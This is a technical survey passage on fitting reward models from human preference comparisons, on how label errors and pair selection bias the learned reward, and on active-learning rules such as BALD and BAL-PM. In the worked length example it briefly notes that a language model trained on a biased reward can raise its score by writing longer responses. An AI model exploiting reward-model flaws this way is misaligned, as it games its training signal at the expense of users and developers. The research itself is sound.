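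The curve can also be estimated from data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) alternates between fitting the rewards and fitting the curve. To fit the curve, it sorts the comparisons by estimated reward gap and averages neighbouring win shares wherever a larger gap has a lower share, until the curve never falls. Unlike a logistic curve, the fitted curve can be flat at 0.5 around a tie. The method improved predictions in tests on football, baseball and tennis results.

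A flat stretch in such a fit is weak evidence of indifference, because too little data can also produce one. If the observed votes on a close pair contradict its estimated order, the averaging step sets its probability to exactly 0.5. With 20 labels on a pair whose true split is 55–45, the worse response gets most of the votes about a quarter of the time. Yamasaki presents the resulting ties as a sensible answer when the data cannot establish an order.

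In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) developed a formal test and used it to check whether a Bradley–Terry model fits Chatbot Arena votes. They fit each chatbot's score on half of the votes and used the other half to estimate the squared distance between the true choice probabilities and the fitted model's. They then simulated data from the model to find the threshold that sampling noise alone would exceed only 5% of the time. They repeated the test with many random splits, for groups of 5 to 21 of the chatbots with the most votes. The estimated distance exceeded the threshold in about 10% of splits for small groups and about 60% for the group of 21, which is fairly strong evidence that a single logistic curve does not describe all of those votes.

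The cumulative normal curve also failed in large groups. This is unsurprising because, after rescaling, it never differs from the Bradley–Terry curve by more than one percentage point. Even 10,000 labels on one pair would leave a standard error of half a point, so the two curves are hard to tell apart. For close pairs, the choice between them therefore matters much less than whether the true curve has a flat stretch at zero.

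Makur and Singh's result does not show whether that flat stretch exists. Their test combines the misfit from all pairs into one number, so the misfit could come entirely from pairs far from a tie. They also kept the order of presentation, so a preference for one position would count as misfit. Most importantly, the items are chatbots, and two chatbots with equal average quality can produce very unequal responses to a given prompt. Even if every vote followed Bradley–Terry for the two responses on the screen, averaging over prompts would generally give a different curve for the chatbots. No published test seems to repeat human labels on individual close pairs often enough to measure the slope at a tie.

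## How errors on close pairs distort the learned reward

Unreliable labels on close pairs reduce precision, so a developer needs more labels to measure the same gap. When the choice model is wrong, they can also bias the learned reward, and collecting more labels does not remove the bias. The size of the bias depends on which pairs the developer chooses to label, so two developers with the same annotators, the same responses and unlimited budgets can end up with different reward models.

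### What maximum likelihood converges to

Suppose a design draws pair z with probability d(z), and let g(z) be the true share of labels that favour the first response. This share may depend on anything that sways annotators, including things other than the reward gap. With unlimited labels, maximum likelihood settles on

θ*(d) = argmin over θ of Σ_z d(z) · KL( g(z) ‖ σ(θᵀz) ),

where

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

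is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how much log-likelihood per label a model loses by predicting q when the true share is p, and it is zero only when the two match.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the true θ makes every term zero, so all designs that cover the features lead to the same θ. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses this property, since the average divergence over all pairs reaches zero only when every reward difference is right. If no θ fits every pair, a better fit on some pairs means a worse fit on others, and d(z) determines how much each pair counts in that trade-off.

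Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove the same result for DPO and construct a case where the choice of which pairs to compare reverses a preference. Responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 0, and annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The language model has only one parameter, so near its starting point it can express only rewards of the form (α, −α, 0). If almost all comparisons are between A and C, the fitted α is close to 1, which ranks A above B even though B is better. With equal numbers of comparisons on all three pairs, α is about −0.43 and B correctly ranks first. If the other two pairs split the remaining comparisons equally, the reversal starts when A against C makes up about 65% of the total.

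In that case the labels were clean and the reward model was too simple. Assuming the wrong choice curve has the same effect, even when label flips are uniform. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the best-fitting gap for a single pair as log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of recorded labels that favour the first response. With 10% of labels flipped, a gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.16, a gap of 2 to 1.42 and a gap of 3 to 1.83. Labelling only close pairs would therefore give rewards at about 80% of their true scale, while labelling only pairs with a gap of 3 would give 61%. Uniform flips preserve the direction of each preference, but errors that favour a particular feature can reverse it.

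### A worked example with length

Suppose the true reward depends only on quality, and annotators tend to choose the longer response when they see no difference in quality. In the close pairs, the responses are equally good but one is one unit longer, and annotators choose it 70% of the time. In the wide-gap pairs, the quality gap is 2. The better response is the longer one in half of these pairs, and annotators choose it 88% of the time, whether it is longer or shorter.

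The developer fits a Bradley–Terry model with a weight a on quality and a weight b on length. The correct values are a = 1 and b = 0. Close pairs alone would give b = log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and wide-gap pairs alone would give 0. A mixture gives roughly the average of these two values, weighted by Fisher information. If a share f of the labels goes to close pairs,

b ≈ 0.25f × 0.85 / (0.25f + 0.105(1 − f)).

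The weights 0.25 and 0.105 are the values of σ′ at gaps of 0 and 2, so a label on a close pair affects the length weight 2.4 times as much as a label on a wide-gap pair. The formula gives about 0.18 when 10% of the pairs are close and 0.77 when 80% are.

For the exact values, we set the derivatives of the weighted KL divergence to zero:

f(0.7 − σ(b)) = ½(1 − f)[σ(2a + b) − σ(2a − b)],

σ(2a + b) + σ(2a − b) = 2σ(2).

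The first equation balances the amount by which the model still underestimates the length preference on close pairs against the length preference it wrongly predicts on wide-gap pairs. The second keeps the average prediction on wide-gap pairs at 88%.

| Share of close pairs | Approximate b | Exact b | Exact a | Predicted share for the better response when it is shorter (true share 88%) | Quality deficit that one extra unit of length hides |
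|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 1.01 | 86% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 82% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 81% | 0.69 |

With 80% close pairs, the reward model ranks a response above any competitor that is one unit shorter and better by less than 0.69. A language model trained on this reward can increase its reward by writing longer responses. The usual standard errors do not reveal this problem. With 10,000 labels, the standard error of b is about 0.03 under the 10% design and 0.02 under the 80% design, so both developers would be confident in their incompatible estimates.

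A larger reward model would not solve the problem, because no model that gives each response a single score can satisfy both the close-pair labels and the wide-gap labels. For example, suppose a good answer and a poor one differ in quality by 2, and each has a long and a short version. The close-pair labels imply that each long version scores 0.85 above its short version, so the gap between the long good answer and the short poor one should exceed the gap between the short good answer and the long poor one by 1.69. But the wide-gap labels imply that both gaps are 2.

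Some annotators may prefer extra detail when two answers are otherwise equal, in which case a positive length weight would partly reflect a real preference. The weight would still depend on how the pairs were chosen, because these annotators' choices on close pairs would conflict with their choices on wide-gap pairs.

A learned reward can depend on how the response pairs were constructed and still rank responses correctly. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study datasets that pair the best of N sampled responses with a rejected one. The reward learned by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data depends on N and on the distribution of the samples. If the rejected response is drawn independently, however, the learned reward still ranks responses in their true order.

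### When the distorted model chooses the next pairs

Active learning uses the model both to fit the labels and to choose the next ones, so a wrong model can do damage twice, as Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out. They split the squared error of a prediction into

(best − truth)² + (fit − best)² + 2(best − truth)(fit − best),

where "best" is the prediction of the best model in the assumed class for the data it will face in use. The last term is positive when the selected data push the fit in the direction in which the model class is already wrong.

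Suppose 10% of the pairs the reward model meets in use are close, so the best available length weight is about 0.17. Training on 80% close pairs gives a weight of 0.76 instead. On a wide-gap pair, where length has no true effect, the squared error is then 0.58: 0.03 from the model class, 0.35 from the selected data and 0.20 because both errors are in the same direction. On close pairs, where the true effect is 0.85, the shift from 0.17 to 0.76 brings the weight closer to the truth. Tang and colleagues propose a selection rule that favours pairs that are informative, are representative and counteract the model's error. In their experiments, it beat selection by information alone.

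Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, compared adaptive and random selection in simulated preference learning. Simulated people chose between a gamble and a sure payoff of zero, and under adaptive selection the learner picked the most informative of 200 gambles at each step. When the learner assumed the right theory of choice, adaptive selection reached the best fit faster than random selection. The researchers then generated choices from cumulative prospect theory, which describes real risky choices fairly well, while the learner still assumed expected utility theory. Over 1,000 simulations of 100 choices each, adaptive selection gave systematically worse predictions than random selection.

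Assuming more noise than the choices contained reduced this bias. In a related experiment with linear regression, Sloman and colleagues got nearly the same improvement when they left the selected points unchanged, so it came from more cautious fitting rather than better selection. The remedy does not carry over directly to reward models, because a Bradley–Terry fit can offset a larger noise scale by making all the weights larger. The assumption therefore changes nothing unless a prior or penalty limits the weights.

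Neither result needs a feedback loop. In the linear regression experiment, the learner's choice of points did not depend on the answers, and unrepresentative selection was enough to cause bias. A loop makes the distortion worse if the model's errors lead it to skip the pairs that would correct them. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) describe an example with photographs of birds in *Active Learning of Robust Models*. If most water birds in the training photographs have water behind them, a classifier learns to use the background. It then confidently labels a water bird standing on land as a land bird. Uncertainty sampling skips that photograph and selects uncertain cases that the classifier mostly gets right.

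The length example has a case similar to this photograph, in which one response is better by 2 and six units shorter than the other. The reward model from the 80% design gives the longer response a 91% chance of winning, but 88% of annotators would choose the shorter one. Smallest-gap selection would rank the pair low, and the DPO variant with the threshold of 1.5 would train on the mistaken prediction.

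Uncertainty sampling would also select pairs whose labels can break the loop, because the same model predicts an exact tie when the shorter response is better by 0.69. If length no longer sways annotators at that gap, 67% of them will choose the shorter response, and their labels will pull the length weight down. Little correction will happen if the pool has few pairs in which the shorter response is better, or if annotators still rely on length when the gap is that large.

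As the reward model improves, true near-ties also make up more of the estimated ties. If annotators fall back on length for many of these pairs, the length weight could grow from round to round while the dataset gets larger and the standard errors shrink.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

After the study of swapped choices, Wu tested how swapped labels affect reward models trained on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Wu swapped labels at random at several rates. In two further conditions, Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest reward margins, or on the 30% with the narrowest. The table gives the results for a model with 86 million parameters.

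| Labels swapped | Test pairs on which the model reversed the clean model's preference |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, widest margins | 23% |
| 30%, narrowest margins | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Errors on the hardest pairs did nearly as much damage as assigning every label at random. A model with 2 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

This result is the opposite of what a simple Bradley–Terry model predicts. If the responses differ in one feature and the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the widest 30% of pairs supply about 70% of the evidence for the direction of the learned ranking, and the closest 30% supply about 2%. Swapping the labels on the widest pairs would therefore reverse the ranking, while swapping them on the closest pairs would leave it unchanged. A deep network may limit the damage on easy pairs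 by learning that the preference is reversed for a recognisable group of them. Pairs with narrow margins may also include many with large true gaps that a reward model has not learned to detect. Both explanations are guesses, and the conflict is a reason to be cautious about generalising the result.

Wu's treatment was also harsher than ordinary human error because it swapped every label in the targeted group. Annotators who can't tell two responses apart would get about half of these labels wrong, which would make the labels uninformative rather than misleading. Swapping every label resembles a consistent bias against the better response on close pairs, and there is no evidence that people have such a bias.

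Accuracy was not very sensitive to random swaps, falling by only 4.5 percentage points at a swap rate of 30%. The average reward margin halved at a swap rate of about 16% in the smaller model and about 33% in the larger one. Uniform swaps should have this effect, since they shrink the reward gaps between responses before they change the order. Wu also had the corrupted models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The scores they gave their picks rose with the number of responses at every swap rate, but the gain measured by the clean model fell from 0.335 with no swaps to about zero at 50%.

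The link between reward and length also grew. The correlation was 0.16 for the clean model, 0.22 with 10% or 20% of labels swapped and 0.29 with 30%. At 50%, the ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation reached 0.39. Unlike in the length example, these swaps were random and did not favour longer responses. With half the labels swapped at random, the labels cannot teach a preference for length. The rank correlation at 50% more likely reflects how the network responds to longer inputs when it has learned little from the labels.

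Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, ran a test that seems closer to the problem of near-ties. They simulated 16,384 training comparisons between two actions with known rewards. In 10% to 80% of the comparisons, they replaced the true choice probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. They measured regret, which is the reward lost by taking the action the learned model ranks first instead of the best one. As the share of replaced comparisons grew, regret rose and varied more between runs.

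Luo and colleagues take this as support for filtering out ambiguous pairs, but their experiment shows the harm from labels that carry no information about the rewards. The replaced probabilities were unrelated to the rewards and averaged 0.5, so each affected label was a fair coin toss, whatever the true gap. Replacing 80% of the labels this way is equivalent to a uniform flip rate of 40%. On real near-ties, the choice probability can still rise with the reward gap, so an annotator's label on a close pair may be informative.

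Their bound on regret is proportional to e^(1/(3 − 2α)), where e is the squared error of the learned reward and α runs from 0 to 1. α is larger when the best action is usually clearly better than the others. For e = 0.001, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 at α = 0 and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1. Because α describes how easy the decisions are, a developer cannot raise it by labelling only wide-gap pairs.

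Random errors can be surprisingly harmless when the data are easy. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model the training examples as two clusters with opposite preferences. Their guarantee of near-zero error holds for flip rates up to

½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) ),

where N is the number of labels and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. Lowering γ from 2 to 0.2 raises the factor (2 + γ)/γ from 2 to 11, so the same tolerance takes about 30 times as many labels. A similar result holds when the errors depend on the reward gap. In both cases the majority of labels still points the right way, which is exactly what fails when annotators pick the longer of two close responses.

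### Losses that correct for flipped labels

If a known share ε of labels is flipped, the developer can build the flips into the likelihood. Let p̂ be the reward model's probability for the recorded preference. The corrected loss for one label is

−log[ (1 − ε)p̂ + ε(1 − p̂) ].

With ε = 0.1 and a true gap of 2, 80.5% of recorded labels favour the better response. The corrected model fits this share with p̂ = (0.805 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.881, the true preference probability.

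Two other corrections for DPO use the same ε. One, called rDPO, changes the loss to

−[ (1 − ε) log p̂ − ε log(1 − p̂) ] / (1 − 2ε),

whose average over flipped labels equals the ordinary loss over clean ones. It also recovers 0.881. The other, cDPO, uses (1 − ε) and ε as soft labels in place of 1 and 0. This makes training less sensitive to single errors but does not undo the flips. In the example it would settle on 0.744, a gap of 1.07, which is further from the truth than the 1.42 from doing nothing.

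Xu and colleagues put their pair-specific flip probability in place of ε and learn it together with the language model. Their loss multiplies the ordinary DPO training step by

(1 − 2ε)p̂ / [ (1 − 2ε)p̂ + ε ].

With ε = 0.1, a label that the model gave a 5% chance has 29% of its usual influence on training. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the model is confidently wrong, as with the much longer response above, it also weakens the labels that could correct the model. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the flip probabilities are accurate, their loss has the same minimiser as ordinary training on clean labels.

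Xu and colleagues report that with 40% of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-scored responses, a model of about 1 billion parameters reached 70.8% accuracy with the new loss and 51.9% with ordinary DPO. However, the simulation suited the method. They flipped a label whenever a function of the pair's features exceeded a threshold, so a model that learned the function could flip those labels back. They also removed pairs with score differences of 0.5 or less before flipping labels, so the test included few close pairs.

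Correcting for the wrong kind of label noise can be worse than not correcting at all. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped labels according to response length to create a bias towards shorter responses. Once 20% of labels were flipped, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, performed worse than ordinary DPO. Their own method did better by giving less weight to pairs whose predicted margin collapses after a small change to the model. They note that a pair with a narrow margin can be either a useful hard example or a brittle one.

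### What a corrected loss cannot repair

The symmetric corrections cannot represent the length example. Xu and colleagues' flip probability is the same whichever response the annotator prefers. Such flips leave an exact tie at 50–50, so the model can only fit a 70% preference for the longer response by giving that response a higher reward.

Qu and colleagues' more general model allows a different flip rate in each direction. If annotators who intend to choose the shorter response switch to the longer one 40% of the time, and never the reverse, a tie produces the observed 70%. A true length advantage of 0.85 with no flips also produces 70%. A developer who has only close-pair labels cannot tell which explanation is right, however many labels they buy. They also need wide-gap pairs in which length varies, or outside knowledge of the flip rates.

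Even a perfect correction for label errors recovers only the reward that would have been learned from clean labels on the selected pairs. In Gopalan and colleagues' case with three responses, the choice of pairs reversed a preference even though the labels were clean.

Reweighting can undo part of the design's influence. If 80% of the labelled pairs are close but only 10% will be close in use, the developer can multiply the loss on close pairs by 1/8 and the loss on wide-gap pairs by 4.5. The length weight then falls from 0.76 to 0.17, the value it would have if 10% of the labelled pairs were close. However, the 10,000 reweighted labels are only about as informative as 2,500 labels drawn in the proportions expected in use. Reweighting cannot work if the design selected no wide-gap pairs.

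Adding new pairs can reduce the distortion further. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a preferred response, change a feature that should not matter, and train on the original and the altered version as a tie. They pick the winner at random, so the feature doesn't predict which version wins. In the length example, adding one such tie for every close pair that people labelled would cut the length weight under the 80% design from 0.76 to 0.39. Close pairs can therefore teach a false preference for length or weaken it, depending on whether length or chance decides the label. The most helpful ties are those to which the current model wrongly assigns a large reward gap. To build ties this way, the developer must already suspect which feature is spurious and be able to change it without changing the quality of the response.

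## Selecting by what the model can still learn instead of by total uncertainty

Corrected losses and reweighting only help after the developer has paid for the labels. A selection rule can try to avoid uninformative labels in advance by estimating how much of the uncertainty about a label comes from uncertainty about the reward parameters, and ignoring the rest. The best-known rule of this kind, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), scores a pair by the mutual information between its label and the parameters, which is how much the label is expected to reveal about them.

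### How the score works

BALD needs several plausible reward models instead of one. Developers usually train an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their starting weights or their samples of the training data. Each member k predicts a probability pₖ that an annotator prefers the first response. If p̄ is the average of these predictions and H(p) is the entropy of a label with probability p, the score is

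H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ).

The entropy rule uses only the first term, the total uncertainty about the label. The second term is the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if we knew which member was right. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic uncertainty, which is large only when the members make confident but conflicting predictions.

| Predictions of the ensemble | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the predictions | Score (bits) |
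|---|---|---|---|
| All members say 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half say 0.9, half say 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Half say 0.9, half say 0.1, and 20% of labels are flipped | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Entropy sampling scores these cases the same because the average prediction is 0.5 in both. In the first case, every member predicts 0.5, so neither label would favour one member over another. In the second, a single label is strong evidence about which half of the ensemble is right. Flipped labels weaken that evidence. If 20% of labels are flipped, a member that predicts 90% of annotators will choose the first response should predict that 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the recorded labels will favour it, and the score falls by two thirds.

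Lindley proposed this measure of information in 1956, and Houlsby and colleagues introduced the name BALD in 2011. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) explains that the score also equals the expected fall in the entropy of the parameters from observing the label. The version based on labels is much easier to compute because a label has two possible values, while a reward model may have billions of parameters.

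Uncertainty sampling would also keep selecting pairs on which annotators have stable but opposite preferences. The BALD score of such a pair is close to zero once the ensemble has enough labels for its members to agree on a preference probability of 0.5.

### How it differs from the D-criterion

If the members' estimates of a pair's gap differ only slightly, with mean Δ and variance v, the score is approximately

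½ σ′(Δ) v

in natural units, or 1.44 times that in bits. This is half the product that the D-criterion uses. The two rules therefore rank pairs in nearly the same order when the gaps are already well estimated. They can differ early on, because the D-criterion evaluates the label's variance at a single estimate of the gap, while BALD averages over all the plausible gaps.

The four example pairs from earlier show the difference. Suppose again that the weights for accuracy and readability are both estimated at 1, with independent normal errors of variance 1.

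| Pair | Estimated gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy | BALD score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.002 |
| Trade-off | 0.2 | 2.13 | 0.997 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Clear win | 2.4 | 1.70 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Walkover | 4.0 | 2.83 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The trade-off still ranks first and the near-duplicate last, as under the D-criterion, but the walkover now ranks ahead of the clear win. The walkover's gap is so uncertain that about 8% of the plausible models prefer the other response, and a label could support those models or rule them out. The D-criterion is calculated as if the estimated gap of 4 were correct, which makes the label almost certain in advance.

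### Questions that people can answer

Some of the clearest evidence for the subtraction comes from robotics, where a person compares two short robot movements. An older rule, volume removal, treats every possible weight vector as a hypothesis. Each answer reduces the weight of the hypotheses under which it was improbable, and the rule picks the question expected to remove the most weight.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that showing the same movement twice is an optimal question under volume removal. Every hypothesis then gives each answer a probability of ½, so any answer halves the weight of every hypothesis. This scores as removing half the volume, even though the relative weights, which are all that matter, stay the same. For two options, the score is 2p̄(1 − p̄), so it ranks questions in the same order as entropy. Bıyık and colleagues point out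 that volume removal worked in practice because the search is hard and usually stops at another question before reaching the useless optimum.

A question can be useless even when its options differ. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give the example of a car that needs to learn how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. To split that range in half, the car would ask whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, which no passenger could answer reliably.

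The 2019 paper replaces volume removal with information gain, which is the same as the BALD score. It describes this score as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. Identical options now get the lowest possible score instead of the highest, as they did under volume removal.

The researchers compared the rules on four simulated tasks, including driving and reaching with a robot arm. They drew 100 reward functions at random and chose questions from 500,000 candidates. They learned the rewards faster with information gain on every task. With information gain, the simulated people also gave far fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, especially to the early questions, and slightly fewer than with random selection. Adding an "about equal" button improved volume removal, because identical options then have a predictable answer, but information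 gain was still better.

They then asked 15 people about the simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. In driving and throwing, participants also said less often that they could not tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

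This is good evidence that information gain beats volume removal, but volume removal is an unusually weak baseline. The study did not ask people to compare information gain with random questions. Its reward models also had only a few weights, so the robot could track its uncertainty fairly accurately.

The score can also be used to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question has a cost in the same units as the information, Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot should stop exactly when no remaining question is expected to provide more information than it costs. The cost can vary between questions, so a developer could assign a higher one to close pairs that take annotators longer to read. Entropy gives no similar stopping point, because a known tie still scores 1 bit after a million labels.

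### A null result for language models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested the idea on human comparisons of summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. They fine-tuned an ensemble from one pre-trained model with 417 million parameters. At each step, they used a selection rule to choose one comparison from 16 random candidates, up to a total of 4,096 labels. One rule was to choose the comparison on which the ensemble members' predicted probabilities varied most. This is close to BALD, although BALD gives more weight to disagreement about lopsided pairs.

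Neither this rule nor uncertainty sampling did significantly better than random selection over five runs. Thompson sampling, which picks a random member and follows its predictions, did no better. Gleave and Irving suggest that uncertainty sampling failed because some comparisons had much noisier labels than others, which could hide differences in epistemic uncertainty. Selecting by disagreement was supposed to solve that problem.

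To find out why it didn't, they trained a model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the true label probabilities. They then checked whether the members of a new ensemble disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so they showed roughly how uncertain each label was, but the members' disagreement didn't reliably show how much of that uncertainty more data could remove.

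Gleave and Irving think the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model. Christiano and colleagues had earlier used ensembles for simulated robots and Atari games, where selecting by disagreement helped in about three quarters of the tasks. Models for such tasks usually train from scratch, which leaves more room for them to differ. The summary experiment also limited what any selection rule could achieve, because each step offered only 16 random candidates, which might all have been about equally informative.

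### BAL-PM: disagreement plus varied prompts

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, returned to the same dataset with a method called BAL-PM. They kept a language model of 7 billion parameters frozen and trained an ensemble of small networks on its features, which made the ensemble much cheaper. BAL-PM then selected pairs by

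BALD score + β × (entropy of the selected prompts),

where β sets the balance between the two. The second term favours prompts that are far from the ones already selected, and it doesn't use the labels at all.

BALD scores each pair as if it were the only one to be labelled next. When labels are bought in batches, several pairs from which the model would learn the same thing therefore all get high scores. For example, if two pairs have identical features, and half the members predict 0.9 for both while the other half predict 0.1, each pair scores 0.53 bits alone. Together they provide only 0.74 bits, so the second label adds 0.21. BatchBALD avoids this double counting by scoring the batch as a whole, but that takes too much computation for large batches.

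Melo and colleagues collected labels in batches of 320. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, while nearly every BAL-PM batch had no repeats until new prompts began to run out. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training data. Plain BALD again did no better than random selection on the Reddit posts, but did better on the news articles. With frozen models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM reduced the number of labels needed on the Reddit posts by about as much.

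An ablation by Melo and colleagues, which changed one part of the method at a time, bears directly on close pairs. Replacing the BALD score with the entropy of the average prediction, while keeping the prompt term, gave much worse results. Since both versions encouraged varied prompts, the original's advantage came from subtracting the aleatoric part. This is the best direct evidence that the subtraction helps with real human labels. The result also fits the low agreement among annotators in such data, which Melo and colleagues put at 60–75%. Removing either part of the score made the results worse.

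The savings would probably be smaller in practice. Melo and colleagues used a validation set of 33,083 labelled comparisons to decide when to stop training and to choose settings such as β. That is more than the total of about 24,000 training labels their method required. The comparison between rules is still fair because every rule had the same validation set, but a developer starting a new project would have to pay for one.

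### Newer tests

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared selection by information gain, disagreement and entropy on 12 simulated control tasks, using five ways of representing uncertainty about a small neural network. Each run started with 8 labels and collected 60 more, simulated with the Bradley–Terry model. Information gain gave the best results overall. Selecting by disagreement or entropy did not beat random selection for the two best-performing representations.

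| Representation of uncertainty | Average advantage of information gain over random selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| The paper's own method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The advantage, measured on a normalised scale of how quickly the model's predictions improved, was statistically significant for three of the five representations. The paper's own method learned well, but it did almost as well with random labels. Some reward models predicted preferences much better than others, yet they led to similar behaviour when Zhou and Biyik used them to train control policies.

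Zhou and Biyik repeated the comparison with labels from crowdworkers, and active selection did not beat random selection under any of the five representations. They think this is because the workers differed in their preferences, which none of the methods could represent. Their choices may also have departed from the Bradley–Terry curve in other ways. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but information gain lost its advantage when the labels no longer came from the model the score assumed.

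Other recent negative results are less informative about BALD. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found no consistent improvement over random selection for language models of up to 7 billion parameters, and its active rule took about 20 times as long per round. But that rule favoured pairs with large predicted gaps, so the paper did not test BALD's subtraction.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) tested InfoMax, a rule based on epistemic uncertainty. From the responses of 30 language models to each prompt, InfoMax selected the pair with the widest confidence interval for the probability of preference. Two new rules that selected pairs with large predicted differences in quality gave better results, both for reward models and for language models fine-tuned on the data. This suggests that the most uncertain pairs are not always the most useful for training. However, an AI judge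 supplied the labels, so the study did not test how human errors on close pairs affect the rules.

### When the assumed noise is wrong

The second term of the score is only as accurate as the model's assumptions about how people choose. If the ensemble ignores the 20% flip rate in the first example, it will score that pair at 0.53 bits, about three times the true value of 0.17. The pair would then rank above one with clean labels on which half the members predict 0.8 and half predict 0.2, even though the clean pair provides more information, at 0.28 bits.

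If all pairs have the same flip rate, this mistake changes the ranking less. A flexible ensemble may also learn lower probabilities from the flipped labels, and its predictions would then already include part of the correction. Errors that depend on the gap are more serious. The table compares a close pair, where half the members estimate a gap of 0.5 and half estimate −0.5, with a wide pair, where half estimate 2 and half estimate 3.

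| True choice curve | Information from the close pair (bits) | Information from the wide pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.044 | 0.013 |
| 20% random flips | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Flips clustered at ties: flip rate ½e^(−\|Δ\|) | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| Indifference up to a gap of 0.5 | 0 | 0.019 |

A rule that assumes Bradley–Terry noise always uses the first row, so it selects the close pair. This is also the right choice if flips are random. If flips cluster at ties, the wide pair is worth over twice as much as the close one, and if annotators can't perceive gaps of up to 0.5, the label on the close pair is worthless. The subtraction removes the noise that Bradley–Terry predicts near a tie, but not any extra noise in people's choices there. Bıyık and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest learning a separate model of each person's choices.

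The same problem can affect how the model learns from a label. Zhou and Biyik's method assumes that the error in every label has a variance of 0.07, but a Bradley–Terry label at a tie has a variance of 0.25. The method therefore treats a label on a tie as at least 3.6 times as informative as it is. This makes the model too confident about close pairs, so the selection rule might stop choosing them too early.

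### When the ensemble is wrong

Disagreement between reward models is a proxy for uncertainty about the true reward, and it can be too low or too high. The models may agree because they share a mistake. In the earlier example of a better response that was six units shorter, every model might have learned the same preference for length. They would then all give the longer response a 91% chance of winning, and the BALD score would be zero, even though most annotators would choose the shorter one. BALD would therefore miss this pair, as smallest-gap selection does.

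Members can also disagree in ways that more labels won't fix. If their random starting weights lead half of them to predict 0.6 and half to predict 0.4 on a true tie, the pair scores 0.029 bits, more than twice the score of the wide pair above. The score will stay at that level if each round of training produces the same split.

Wrong labels may create disagreement too. *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* (2021) relabelled 5,000 or 10,000 images of handwritten digits, giving each digit from 0 to 8 the label of the next digit. BALD and a variance-based rule were both likely to select these images because their labels caused large changes in the model. These errors were systematic, unlike an undecided annotator's guesses, so the test is only a loose guide to preference labels.

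Even when epistemic uncertainty is estimated accurately, reducing it may not be useful. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* argues that gaining information about the parameters doesn't necessarily improve the predictions a developer cares about, and that BALD ignores which inputs the model will receive in use. A pair on an obscure topic can score highly because the model has learned little about that topic, even if users almost never ask about it.

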